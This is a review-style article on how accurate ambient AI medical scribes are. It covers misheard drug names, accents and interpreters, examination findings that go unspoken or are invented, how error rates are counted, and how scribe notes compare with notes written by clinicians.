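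That figure doesn't apply directly to ambient scribes because it comes from dictation. Dictation is easier to transcribe in that one speaker talks close to the microphone, but 70% of these recordings came over telephone lines, and dictation probably contains more drug names per minute than conversation. Appen also gave the services no vocabulary hints, and because it sells speech data, it has an interest in finding gaps. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* is more reassuring. None of the six primary care scribes tested was consistently free of errors, but the evaluators saw no mistakes in names or numbers.

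Cardiology has a more demanding vocabulary. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the cardiologists Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe using the scribe built into the Epic health record at OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". Nebivolol, a heart and blood pressure drug, became "patient rapporteert geen lol", or "patient reports no fun". Meijer and de Jong do not count errors, but they call the recording of medicines "sometimes pixel-perfect, sometimes plainly wrong".

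The nebivolol error shows how a plausible sentence can hide a recognition error. "Lol" matches the end of the drug's name, so the speech recognition presumably produced familiar Dutch words instead. The language model then seems to have turned them into a statement that would fit in a patient's history. The table lists the Dutch errors with some of Appen's, roughly from easiest to hardest to notice.

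| Spoken | Written | What a reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| Pantoprazole | "Plant care" | Nonsense |
| Trelegy, an inhaler | "g y" | A gap where the drug should be |
| Nebivolol | "Patient reports no fun" | An odd phrase that could pass for low mood |
| Zoloft, an antidepressant | Zolpidem, a sleeping pill | A real drug |
| Hyponatremia, low blood sodium | Hypernatremia, high blood sodium | A real condition that needs the opposite treatment |
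| Lantus (insulin), 10 units | Lantus, 18 units | A believable dose |

Only someone who remembers the conversation or knows the patient could spot the last three. All seven services confused the two sodium disorders, and three of them made the insulin error.

Ambient AI scribes still make errors with unusual medicines in routine use. Clinicians at Irvine told Guo and colleagues that the software misspelled less common drugs, including chemotherapy infusions, and one said it recognised a drug in one mention but not in another. Abridge, which supplies the software, claims in *Becoming the Benchmark for Healthcare AI* that its system makes 83% fewer transcription errors on new medications than the next-best commercial system. Because this figure is relative to a competitor, clinicians can't use it to work out how many errors remain.

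### Accents, mixed languages and interpreters

The Irvine clinicians also linked wrong terms to accents and unclear audio. In Behling's tests, the small Whisper model's error rate on medical terms was 30.8% for recordings of accented English from India and 23.4% for the British mock consultations. The Indian recordings also contained many more drug names and other medical terms, so accent may not explain the whole gap.

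Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, argue that Indian consultations need their own tests. Many last about two minutes. Speakers mix languages within a sentence, relatives often answer for the patient, and models built elsewhere may not know local brand names for medicines. Turning patients' words into medical terms can also be harder. If a patient says "sir phata ja raha hai", Hindi for "my head is splitting", the note should record a severe headache. In a sample of 150 simulated Indian consultations, patients used medical vocabulary in 16% of their turns, compared with 24% and 28% in two sets of simulated Western consultations.

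The researchers found no large public set of real Indian consultations to test scribes on. They also interviewed people at four organisations that build or deploy scribes in India, and each had its own data and methods. One preferred a keyword error rate, which covers only clinically important words, to the usual word error rate. Another mainly tracked cost and time. Hospitals therefore can't compare the products' results. The researchers did not measure how accurate any of the scribes are.

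Scribes can work in more than one language. Tan and colleagues studied a Singapore hospital tool that identifies the language of each word and writes the note from the mixed transcript, without translating it first. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* reports that its scribe produced accurate and thorough notes in real clinics. But most published evaluations have involved English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, according to the review *Beyond Time Saved*, even though switching between languages is normal in places such as Singapore.

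An interpreter can also change a patient's or clinician's words before they reach the scribe. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues wrote five scenarios in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Medical students acted them out, and the researchers ran the recordings through two commercial scribes in August 2025. One scribe repeated 11 of the errors in its notes and the other repeated 12. Most were errors in interpreting the patient's words. The scenarios contained ten of these, and one scribe repeated eight while the other repeated all ten. When the interpreter changed a patient's "itchy" throat to a "burning" one in English, both scribes recorded it as burning.

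In one scenario the interpreter did not mention a child's wheezing, but one AI scribe recorded it, presumably from the original Spanish. A scribe that understands both languages could in principle catch an interpreter's mistakes.

The notes could also conceal the interpreter's errors. In another scenario, the doctor advised two painkiller tablets every six hours and the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six hours, which Rabotin and colleagues counted as a success because the error had not spread. But the patient would go home expecting to take six doses a day instead of four, and the notes would not show the misunderstanding. In a third, the doctor asked about black stools and bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had denied black stools as well. The percentages are rough because the study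 used only 20 scripted errors and one pair of languages, but these examples are a good reason to check the instructions with the patient before relying on the note.

### Terms needed for coding and payment

A note can be accurate and readable but still lack the exact term that a payment system needs. In the UK, the Quality and Outcomes Framework pays general practices for meeting standards of care, which they demonstrate through coded entries in patients' records. A colleague would understand "told him to pack in the cigarettes", but a computer search for coded advice on stopping smoking would not find it. Primary care staff in the English Midlands told Cresswell that it mattered to them that notes contain the terms and details this coding requires. She thinks including them is likely to be key to wider adoption.

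In the United States, several Irvine clinicians added details about the severity of an illness because the draft did not support the billing level they needed. Codes often require a precise diagnosis, which can conflict with recording only what the conversation supports. A scribe designed to produce billable terms could make excessive specificity worse. Guo and colleagues mention upcoding, or billing for more serious or complex care than the patient received, among the wider concerns about these tools.

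### Getting the right term into the draft

Giving the software a list of likely terms takes little effort, and the Included Health test suggests that it improves transcription. The list has to include the right words, though, and Irvine clinicians wanted suppliers to keep updating the drug names their software recognises. A list might also make the software more likely to write down a listed drug when the doctor has named a similar-sounding one.

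Other methods correct the transcript afterwards. *MedSpeak* (2026) combines a language model with a map of medical terms that sound alike or have related meanings. On spoken exam questions, it reduced the word error rate from 7.72% to 2.99%. Most of that improvement seems to have come from training the language model for the task, because a trained system without the map reached 3.58%. *MedAstra* (2026) focuses on easily confused terms. Accuracy on these terms was 71.6% with a plain transcript, 82.4% with *MedSpeak* and 89.6% with *MedAstra*. These are large gains, but both systems were designed for answering spoken medical questions, and people speak less tidily in a consultation.

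Templates mainly help with translating spoken words into suitable written terms. They can be used to instruct the language model to write the history in medical terms and the patient's summary in plain ones. They can't recover a misheard drug name, although a template with a separate line for each dose would make a missing dose obvious.

The patient's medication list can help with both tasks. Meijer and de Jong explain that when someone says only "diuretic", a scribe with access to the record can match it to the patient's prescription for furosemide, 20 mg once a day. A stand-alone recorder can't do this. The note is then more specific than the conversation, so it is correct only if the list is up to date and the patient takes the drugs as listed. The list also won't include a newly prescribed drug.

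A camera can provide similar context by letting the software read the packaging. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes simulated medication histories in which the scribe got 2% of 2,160 items wrong, including eight drug names and eight strengths or forms. Several of these errors involved products that combine two drugs.

The simplest remedy is for the clinician to say drug names and doses clearly, which also works for new prescriptions. Some Irvine clinicians recap the plan problem by problem at the end of the visit, which gives the software a second chance to capture each name. Guo and colleagues call for research into whether speaking with the software in mind improves notes without making the visit worse for patients. They warn that extra jargon could confuse people, especially those with limited English. Some clinicians in the Midlands also worried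 that they sounded artificial, or "like a parrot". A phrase such as "nebivolol, your blood pressure tablet" avoids some of these problems because it tells the patient what the drug is for and gives the software both the name and a clue that it is a drug.

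## What clinicians see or think but do not say aloud

A scribe that works only from sound can record only what someone says. Better speech recognition might correct "plant care" to pantoprazole, but it can't describe a rash that the doctor looks at without mentioning. Knoll and colleagues interviewed seven clinicians about their note-taking, and all seven said their notes often include things nobody says aloud, such as what they see on the video feed or the patient's general demeanour. Babylon later tried its software in real consultations and warned the clinicians that the tool could not capture such observations.

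The table gives a made-up example of each kind of unspoken material, with the words a scribe would have to work from.

| Unspoken material | What the clinician sees or thinks | What the recording contains |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and demeanour | The patient is pale and avoids eye contact | "I'm fine, really" |
| Examination findings | The abdomen is tender low on the right side | "Tell me if this hurts" |
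| Gestures | The patient presses a fist to the middle of the chest | "It hurts here" |
| The reason behind a question | Numbness between the legs could mean that a slipped disc is pressing on nerves | "Any numbness when you wipe?" |
| Suspicion | The bruises do not fit the fall the patient describes | "I fell down the stairs" |

Another person in the room could see the pale face, the fist and the bruises, but only the doctor knows the reason for asking about numbness. If the patient says no, a draft that records "no numbness" is accurate, but a reader may not realise that the doctor was checking for an emergency.

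Some of the lost material is audible. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) describes a September 2026 review in which three University of Edinburgh researchers examined 27 articles. They point out that silence can signal hesitation or discomfort but leaves no trace in a transcript. Speech recognition also tends to omit or mistranscribe sounds such as "um" and "hmm", which can express doubt. Only 13 of the articles were empirical studies. The reviewers acknowledge that their account of the risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces, so it is better evidence of what people worry about than of how often those problems occur.

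Patients have similar concerns. Some of those interviewed by van Linschoten and colleagues in the Netherlands thought a scribe might miss sarcasm or a facial expression. A sarcastic "Oh, those tablets were marvellous" could enter the note as praise. Others expected the GP to catch such mistakes when editing.

### Examination findings that never reach the note

Almost all of the twelve Dutch GPs said the scribe did not summarise the physical examination correctly, so they had to type that section themselves. Van Linschoten and colleagues attributed this to GPs not saying their findings aloud in enough detail. If a doctor listens to a patient's chest and says only "that all sounds fine", the software can't determine whether the doctor checked for wheeze, counted the breaths or compared the two lungs.

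Even after GPs typed in findings, the number of recorded findings and measurements still fell by 20% (margin of error 8% to 31%). Patients brought slightly different complaints in the two periods, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for the reason for the visit.

Van Linschoten and colleagues suspect that GPs relied too much on the scribe. A GP may put less effort into the remaining section when software has written most of the note. If so, asking clinicians to correct the draft is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The study can't confirm this because nobody compared the notes with what the GPs had found. The count also gives a normal temperature the same weight as a new lump, so it doesn't show how much the missing findings mattered.

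### Examinations that never took place

A missing examination is fairly easy to notice, but sometimes the scribe fills the gap with an examination that nobody performed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes and counted only the errors that a strict panel of AI models upheld. Two of the scribes wrote examination findings for telephone consultations. In one consultation, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't, yet the note has a physical examination section that describes the rash.

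The panel confirmed 42 findings of this kind, 31 from one product and 11 from the other, and rated 33 of them highly important. The same mistake could turn up in several searches, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 13 separate errors in ten consultations. They don't give a rate because they couldn't tell how many of the other consultations were also remote. The third product had no findings in this group, but it used written transcripts while the other two used recordings, so the comparison isn't fair.

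The scribes had recorded the patient's history as examination findings. If a caller says "it's red and bumpy and it goes all the way up my arm", a language model with an Objective section to fill can write "raised red rash on the arm". The description may be correct, but the note no longer shows whether a clinician examined the rash or the patient described it by phone, and the next doctor will probably give more weight to a rash that a colleague examined.

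The panel confirmed 13 findings, from four consultations, in which a scribe entered unmeasured or garbled values as clinical measurements. One patient had taken their own temperature at home, but the note listed it as an observed measurement of 13.7°C, which is impossible for someone well enough to hold a conversation.

This also happens outside tests. A doctor in Canada, writing in the New Statesman, describes noticing that a scribe had recorded findings from examinations the doctor had not performed and advice the doctor had not given.

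Invented examination findings are easy to prove after a telephone consultation, because the doctor could not have examined the patient. In a face-to-face visit, "chest clear" might be an invention, or the doctor might have listened to the chest without commenting. A transcript can't show which, so an audit based on transcripts will miss many invented findings from face-to-face visits. Only the doctor can catch them reliably. Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to check whether a note records an examination that the consultation could not have included. This check is quick after a phone call but likely to be much harder after a busy clinic with a dozen similar examinations.

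### Saying more aloud

Some clinicians in the English Midlands told Cresswell that the scribe had trouble capturing the reasoning behind their questions. Several began to explain their observations and thinking as they went, to help the patient follow and the software record them. Some felt this reinforced good practice, while others found it disrupted how they normally talked to patients. One GP spoke "as if there was a ghost in the room" and became "a bit more robotic". A researcher watching a hospital clinic also noted that a clinician sometimes sounded mechanical.

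Clinicians elsewhere are also divided over narrating examinations aloud. Engan, Landstad and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, surveyed 31 physicians and psychologists who had used a scribe for about four weeks at Norwegian rehabilitation centres. One respondent listed repeating findings aloud and explaining more during the examination among the benefits. Medical Economics quotes Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, calling narration "a little weird if you have never done that before", and reports that it put some of his colleagues off using a scribe.

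Van Linschoten and colleagues suggest encouraging GPs to speak their findings, which would also inform the patient. But a doctor would normally finish the examination, work out what the findings mean and then decide how to explain them. If the doctor narrates instead, the patient and any relative in the room could hear "hard, irregular lump, about two centimetres" minutes before anyone explains what it might be. This may frighten the patient about a lump that turns out to be harmless.

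A doctor could instead say, "I can feel a small lump here, and I'll explain what I think when I've finished," and type the details later. This is kinder to the patient, but it means the doctor has to type part of the note. There is little evidence on how patients experience hearing findings spoken aloud. Cresswell interviewed staff and suppliers, and the themes from van Linschoten and colleagues' 48 patient interviews don't include it.

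A scribe may record a finding incorrectly even when someone says it aloud. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, a patient reported inflamed knees, and on examination the knees were swollen and red. One scribe recorded that the patient denied both.

Reasoning is harder to narrate than findings. A doctor can easily say, "I'm asking about numbness to make sure the nerves in your back are all right," and many patients would welcome the explanation. But a doctor who is considering several diagnoses may not want to mention cancer to someone who almost certainly doesn't have it. A doctor who suspects violence may be unable to say so if the person who caused the bruises is in the room. Clinicians in the Midlands typically stopped the recording after the patient had left, which gave them a chance to add thoughts they had kept to themselves, though they would then be dictating.

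Writing a note can also prompt reasoning that would not otherwise occur. Wachter recalls that typing a note used to remind him, mid-sentence, of questions he had not asked. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, a summary of the review, warns that scribes could deprive clinicians of opportunities to develop reasoning skills. Narrating aloud may not replace this benefit, because a doctor can describe a line of thought without noticing a gap that writing might have exposed.

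### Leaving a blank or typing the findings

Scribe software can avoid inventing examination findings by leaving that section to the clinician. Morse and colleagues built the Included Health scribe this way because the Objective section depends mainly on observation and physical examination. The software drafts the history, a summary of earlier visits and measurements, and the assessment and plan. It bases the assessment on what the clinician discussed with the patient, so it would still omit a diagnosis that the clinician considered but never mentioned.

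Leaving the examination section blank is sensible for a telehealth company, whose clinicians can do only a limited examination. It would save less work for an orthopaedic surgeon or a GP who examines most patients. It also doesn't stop a model from describing an examination elsewhere in the note.

Clinicians then have to add the missing information by hand. In the Midlands, they added drug doses and relevant history that the summary had missed, as well as items that people rarely say in a consultation, such as prescription numbers and reimbursement codes. The Dutch GPs still had to do this work with the version integrated into the health record, because it could not transfer measurements to the vital signs section.

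Van Linschoten and colleagues propose templates that adapt to the content of the visit. For a patient with a cough, the software might add lines for temperature, oxygen level and chest sounds. These lines would need to start empty. Filling them in advance with normal findings would save typing, but a hurried clinician could then sign a note recording an examination that never happened. Fox and colleagues found this problem in the telephone notes.

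### Adding a camera

A camera can capture some of what the clinician sees. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, researchers in Australia tested this on medication histories, in which a pharmacist asks a patient what they take and how. Ten pharmacists worked in pairs, one playing the patient and the other wearing Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses that recorded sound and video. Each fictional patient took about three to five medicines, and most of the boxes and bottles were available.

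The researchers used ten recordings to refine their instructions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model and 100 others to test it. Gemini filled in set fields for each patient and medicine, then checked its answers against the recording. They repeated the test using only the audio. The researchers treated a pharmacist's record of each interview, which a second pharmacist had checked, as the correct answer.

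| Field | Correct with video and sound | Correct with sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's name, date of birth and allergies | 96% | 91% |
| Name of medicine | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for taking it | 99% | 99% |
| Other relevant notes | 98% | 99% |
| All fields | 98% | 81% |

The camera made the biggest difference to strength and form, presumably because people rarely read "500 mg modified-release tablets" off a box when they can hold it up to the camera. It made no difference to the reason for taking a medicine, which patients usually have to explain in words. For the names of medicines, the benefit ranged from 5 to 47 percentage points across pharmacists, perhaps because some read the names aloud more often than others.

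Video reduced omissions from 358 to 10. Wrong entries also fell, from 52 to 36, but that difference could be due to chance. Without video, 358 of the 410 errors were omissions. Given fixed fields to complete, the model mostly marked information as missing instead of making it up. This suggests that better design could prevent at least some of the invented examinations in other scribes' notes.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of video. The researchers had refined the software's instructions using video, so the sound-only version might have improved with instructions written for it. The rooms were quiet and well lit, and the medicine labels were new. Real patients often forget to bring their medicines. The software also worked from recordings uploaded after the interview, not during it.

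Reading a label is also a much narrower task than judging whether someone looks ill. The researchers suggest that a camera could detect laboured breathing, a guarded posture or signs of pain, which the clinician would then see as suggested text, but they did not test this. A camera can't record a lump the doctor feels, a heart murmur the doctor hears or the reason the doctor asked a question. Patients may also object to video more than to sound, particularly when undressed. The researchers mention still photographs as a more private alternative, though these would work better for medicine boxes than for behaviour.

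### Mental health, rehabilitation and the patient's story

Much of a psychiatric examination is observing how the patient looks, moves and speaks, and whether their expression matches what they say. A sound-only scribe therefore misses a large part of the findings. Clinicians at Included Health used the scribe in about 10% of therapy and psychiatry visits, compared with nearly 70% of virtual primary care visits. Morse and colleagues don't say why, and privacy may matter as much as the quality of the notes. Some of the Dutch GPs, however, found the summaries particularly useful for long consultations about psychiatric complaints, where there is a lot of talk to condense.

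The Norwegian clinicians worked in rehabilitation, where a patient's work, family and state of mind can affect recovery as much as the injury does. They liked the scribe overall. When they rated one of its notes on eight qualities, thoroughness scored lowest, averaging 3.9 out of five, compared with 4.6 for being easy to understand. One wrote that the scribe filtered out talk of upbringing and conflicts, which can be important. Another wanted a template with room for psychological and social circumstances. A third said the scribe left out large parts of long conversations.

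Patients had said these things aloud, but the software treated them as irrelevant. One respondent praised the scribe for leaving out small talk, but the same filtering can remove a remark about a divorce. Better instructions could help the software keep such remarks, though they can't help it capture a facial expression. They would also need to limit what the model adds, since another clinician complained of interpretations that "you don't fully stand behind". These are individual comments from volunteers who used one product in early 2025, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

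Engan and colleagues also found that 21 of the 31 clinicians agreed that the scribe helped them pay attention to what patients said and to non-verbal cues. This is a benefit, but clinicians who no longer have to type may notice more of what the scribe can't record, and they still have to write those observations down themselves.

More broadly, the Edinburgh reviewers argue that the note strips out the patient's own story, including their values, concerns and experience of living with the illness. It also leaves out the chat at the start of a visit, from which a clinician can learn a great deal. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* makes a similar case, adding that patients' own explanations of their illness may disappear from records that favour standard biomedical facts. For example, a patient might say that the headaches began after a bereavement, and the note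 might record only "headaches for three months".

Patients' stories could well be lost from the notes, but there is little direct evidence that scribes make this worse. *Beyond Time Saved* treats the loss as a hypothesis to test, not an established harm. Clinicians' own notes are also imperfect, since a GP's two-line note has no room to describe a bereavement. In the Dutch study, the number of details about a patient's context did not clearly change overall, but it rose when the researchers compared only the consultations in which GPs had followed the study plan. Those details were the closest measure in these studies of a patient's experience of illness, though they are not the same thing. Some of the Dutch patients expected a scribe's notes to be fuller and less influenced by the GP's interpretation.

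A patient who knows software is listening may also say less. The Edinburgh reviewers name substance use, domestic violence and mental health as subjects patients might avoid. One of the Norwegian clinicians felt recording made difficult topics harder to discuss. Most of the Dutch patients said the scribe did not inhibit them, though a few who already found it hard to talk about psychological problems thought it might make this slightly harder. People who agree to an interview about a scribe may be more relaxed about it than those who don't. The Dutch GPs said they could switch the scribe off if a patient seemed uncomfortable. They would then have to write that part of the note themselves.

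## How often drafts are wrong and how clinicians decide whether to trust them

A clinician who has typed in the missing examination findings still has to check everything the scribe wrote. How closely they need to read depends on how often drafts are wrong and how easy the mistakes are to spot. Published error rates range from about 1% to more than 90%, largely because researchers define and count errors differently.

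### Types of error

The examples in this table come from Fox and colleagues, a Californian pilot (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*), and a test of five scribes (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*).

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
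| Omission | The draft leaves out something relevant that someone said | The clinician says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis; the draft gives the advice but no diagnosis |
| Hallucination | Nothing in the consultation supports the statement | The patient's name is inaudible; the draft calls them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Wrong speaker | The draft attributes a remark to the wrong person | The clinician mentions a drug's side effect; the draft attributes the comment to the patient |
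| Reversed meaning | The draft states the opposite of what happened | The examination finds the patient lethargic; the draft says "alert" |
| Retracted plan recorded as done | The draft treats a suggestion the clinician withdrew as care the patient received | The clinician proposes a thumb splint, then switches to a wrist brace; the draft says the splint was applied |

Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested recorded a thumb splint that the clinician had mentioned but immediately corrected with "sorry yeah not a thumb spica". This error doesn't fit the usual categories, because the splint wasn't made up. It happened in only one consultation, so nobody knows how common such errors are, but people often correct themselves when they talk.

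The boundaries between the other types of error depend on the reviewer's judgement. A missing remark counts as an omission only if the reviewer thinks it belonged in the note, and whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on how much inference the reviewer allows.

### An audit of three scribes

Fox and colleagues are unusually open about these judgements in their August 2026 audit. They tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations: the 57 mock consultations in PriMock57, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. One product wrote two versions of most notes, bringing the total to 565 notes. None of the products had access to a patient record.

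A language model searched each note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for a particular kind of mistake, and one looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend the draft. A third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 of the 5,898 findings, about one in ten. Several searches often caught the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

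Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, margin of error 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one upheld error. The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but the product with the lowest rate was the one that worked from written transcripts, so the rates can't be used to rank the products. Most of the upheld errors were serious, with 476 of the 617 graded findings rated on a written clinical scale as plausibly able to change a patient's care or safety. However, the earlier steps had already removed many of the trivial findings.

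Allergies and medicines formed the largest group, with 111 findings. One draft gave half the paracetamol dose the clinician had specified. Another replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the draft recorded an aspirin allergy even though the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. This entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

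The next largest group, with 93 findings, was invented names and sexes. A patient who introduced himself as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". Another 53 findings were diagnoses the clinician had stated but the draft left out. All 53 came from one product, in both of its templates, so its note format is probably the cause. Scribes also turned plans into completed actions. One recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it, and another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had offered a choice between them.

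Some of these errors would be less likely in a scribe connected to the health record, which would normally contain the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The rate for integrated scribes could differ, because this figure assumes that a record would prevent every error of those two kinds and no others. When the recording lacked a detail, these products invented one instead of marking it as unknown, and that behaviour matters in any setting.

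Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But they also agreed with all 13 rejected findings mixed into the samples, so they disagreed with only one of the 46 findings they checked. Either almost everything the software flagged was a real error, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

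The audit has other limits. It used simulated consultations, and no clinician wrote notes on the same set for comparison. The researchers also build evaluation tools commercially, although they published their prompts and all 618 findings so that others can repeat the work.

### How the counting method changes the rate

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their method affected the result. They took 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 of the possible errors, and had one of the panel's models review them again with the same transcripts but a different instruction. They had originally told the model to reject a possible error if the draft was at all defensible. This time they told it to uphold the error if a reasonable reviewer would want a correction, however minor, before the note entered the record.

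The model confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%, although the scribes' text was the same.

Reviewers can disagree about whether misplaced information counts as an error. If a draft puts a true statement under the wrong heading, a strict reviewer can accept it because the fact is in the note, but a lenient reviewer would want it moved. Of the misplaced-information errors in the sample, the full panel upheld 4.3% and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

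The measured error rate also depends on the reviewer. Given the same strict instruction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found errors in 27.8% of the sampled notes and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 54.8%. Using human reviewers would not settle the rate. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians agreed only modestly on whether flagged errors were genuine.

Whether 27.8% or 96.5% is the more useful error rate depends on what a hospital wants to know. The strict standard is closer to what it needs for counting drafts with an indisputable mistake, and the lenient one for counting drafts that need editing. Suppliers can also choose a method that makes their product look better. When one company's research team accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported, the share of its notes counted as having a hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. Another company published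 an accuracy figure of 90.2%, but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical. NHS England requires organisations to obtain the supplier's error rate before they adopt a scribe, but they can't compare two suppliers' rates without knowing how each one counted errors.

### What other studies count

Taylor and colleagues asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis to assess drafts of their own consultations. In July and August 2024, the physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and information from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

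Their headline result is that 94.7% of drafts had no significant errors, meaning none that scored 4 or 5. Errors at that level included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin. Errors that scored 3 did not count, and these included a false statement that a patient was taking methadone. Only 68% of drafts received a perfect score. The remaining 32% is close to the audit's 31.3%, but the methods differ so much that the match may well be a coincidence.

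The doctors in this pilot had been in the room, so they could notice things that no transcript contains. But they were volunteers, most rated fewer notes than the researchers asked for, and they could report an omission only if they remembered what was missing.

Anderson and colleagues listed the key facts of each case in advance, so they didn't have to rely on memory to find errors. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and one free one, then checked which facts reached the notes. On average, 26.3% were missing or wrong. The free scribe raised the average with a rate of 46.1%, while the commercial ones ranged from 16.7% to 23.3%. The scribes often failed on different facts, and only 35.8% of the facts were correct in the notes from all five.

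The most dangerous error came from the free product. The clinician had planned to immediately admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis and to start a specific intravenous antibiotic. The draft said the clinician would consider admission, and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

Error rates are much lower when measured per sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect care. If hallucinations occurred independently at that rate, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one.

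| Study | Who looked for errors | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, strict standard | AI panel | Notes with at least one error | 31.3% |
| Fox and colleagues, lenient standard | One AI model | Notes with at least one error, in a sample | 96.5% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Physicians rating their own drafts | Notes with an omission | 18% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Physicians rating their own drafts | Notes with a serious error | 5.3% |
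| Anderson and colleagues | Researchers with a list of key facts | Facts missing or wrong | 26.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Clinicians reading each sentence | Sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% |

The most common type of error also seems to differ between these studies. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors that Anderson and colleagues found but 23.1% of those in the audit. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, a simulated test by Biro and colleagues, omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of another's.

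The methods probably explain much of the gap between the audit and the other studies. A reviewer who starts with a list of facts will notice every one that is missing, but the audit's panel could reject an omission because the fact seemed unimportant or appeared elsewhere in the note. The panel upheld 6.1% of possible omissions, compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications. The gap mostly disappears when the studies are compared by the share of notes containing an omission, which was 15.4% in the audit and 18% in the Californian pilot. Omissions are therefore common in all of these studies, and they were the most frequent error in every study where people counted the errors.

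### Comparison with notes written by people

Error rates for scribes are more informative when compared with those for the notes they replace. In the largest direct comparison, Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration found that AI notes scored lower than human notes in all ten areas of quality. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which came from software. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher for every visit, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale.

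Two of the recordings contained accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both people wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes performed worst on the recordings with noise or masks.

The study shows that clinicians can write better notes than AI scribes from the same recording. It is less certain that they do so in a busy clinic, because the people in the study only had to listen and write, without examining a patient or running late for the next one. The comparison also used unedited drafts, although clinicians are supposed to correct a draft before signing it.

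A small hospital trial gave the opposite result. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, while the notes clinicians wrote for the same appointments averaged 34.6. The AI notes scored higher on thoroughness and organisation, two of the areas where AI notes did worst in the veterans' study, but slightly lower on accuracy. This is weak evidence because the trial compared only 18 pairs of notes. The scribe may have compared so well because the human notes came from ordinary practice.

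Both studies used versions of the PDQI, a scoring system in which raters judge how accurate, thorough, useful and well organised a note is. These scores are partly subjective. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, two people rated each of 220 emergency department notes, and their scores barely correlated. Using six raters per note, as the veterans' study did, reduces this problem. Notes with missing facts can also score highly. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six scribes produced notes rated good to excellent, yet omissions persisted.

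Few studies count errors in human notes directly. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* compared notes written by specialists with notes from the company Suki's AI scribe for the same 97 recorded visits. Reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the specialists'. Both figures come from a single yes-or-no question, and all the paper's authors had links to Suki.

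A reviewer who compares a physician's note with a recording will flag anything that nobody said as a hallucination, including sound inferences. *FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025), a report by the scribe company Corti, used software to trace the statements in PriMock57 notes back to the transcripts. The software traced 97.1% of the statements in a standard AI draft but only 92.2% of those in the doctors' own notes. Doctors also record what they see and conclude, so a transcript is a fairer standard for a scribe than for a clinician.

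Clinicians' own notes contain errors too, and the available figures don't show whether a corrected scribe note has more or fewer.

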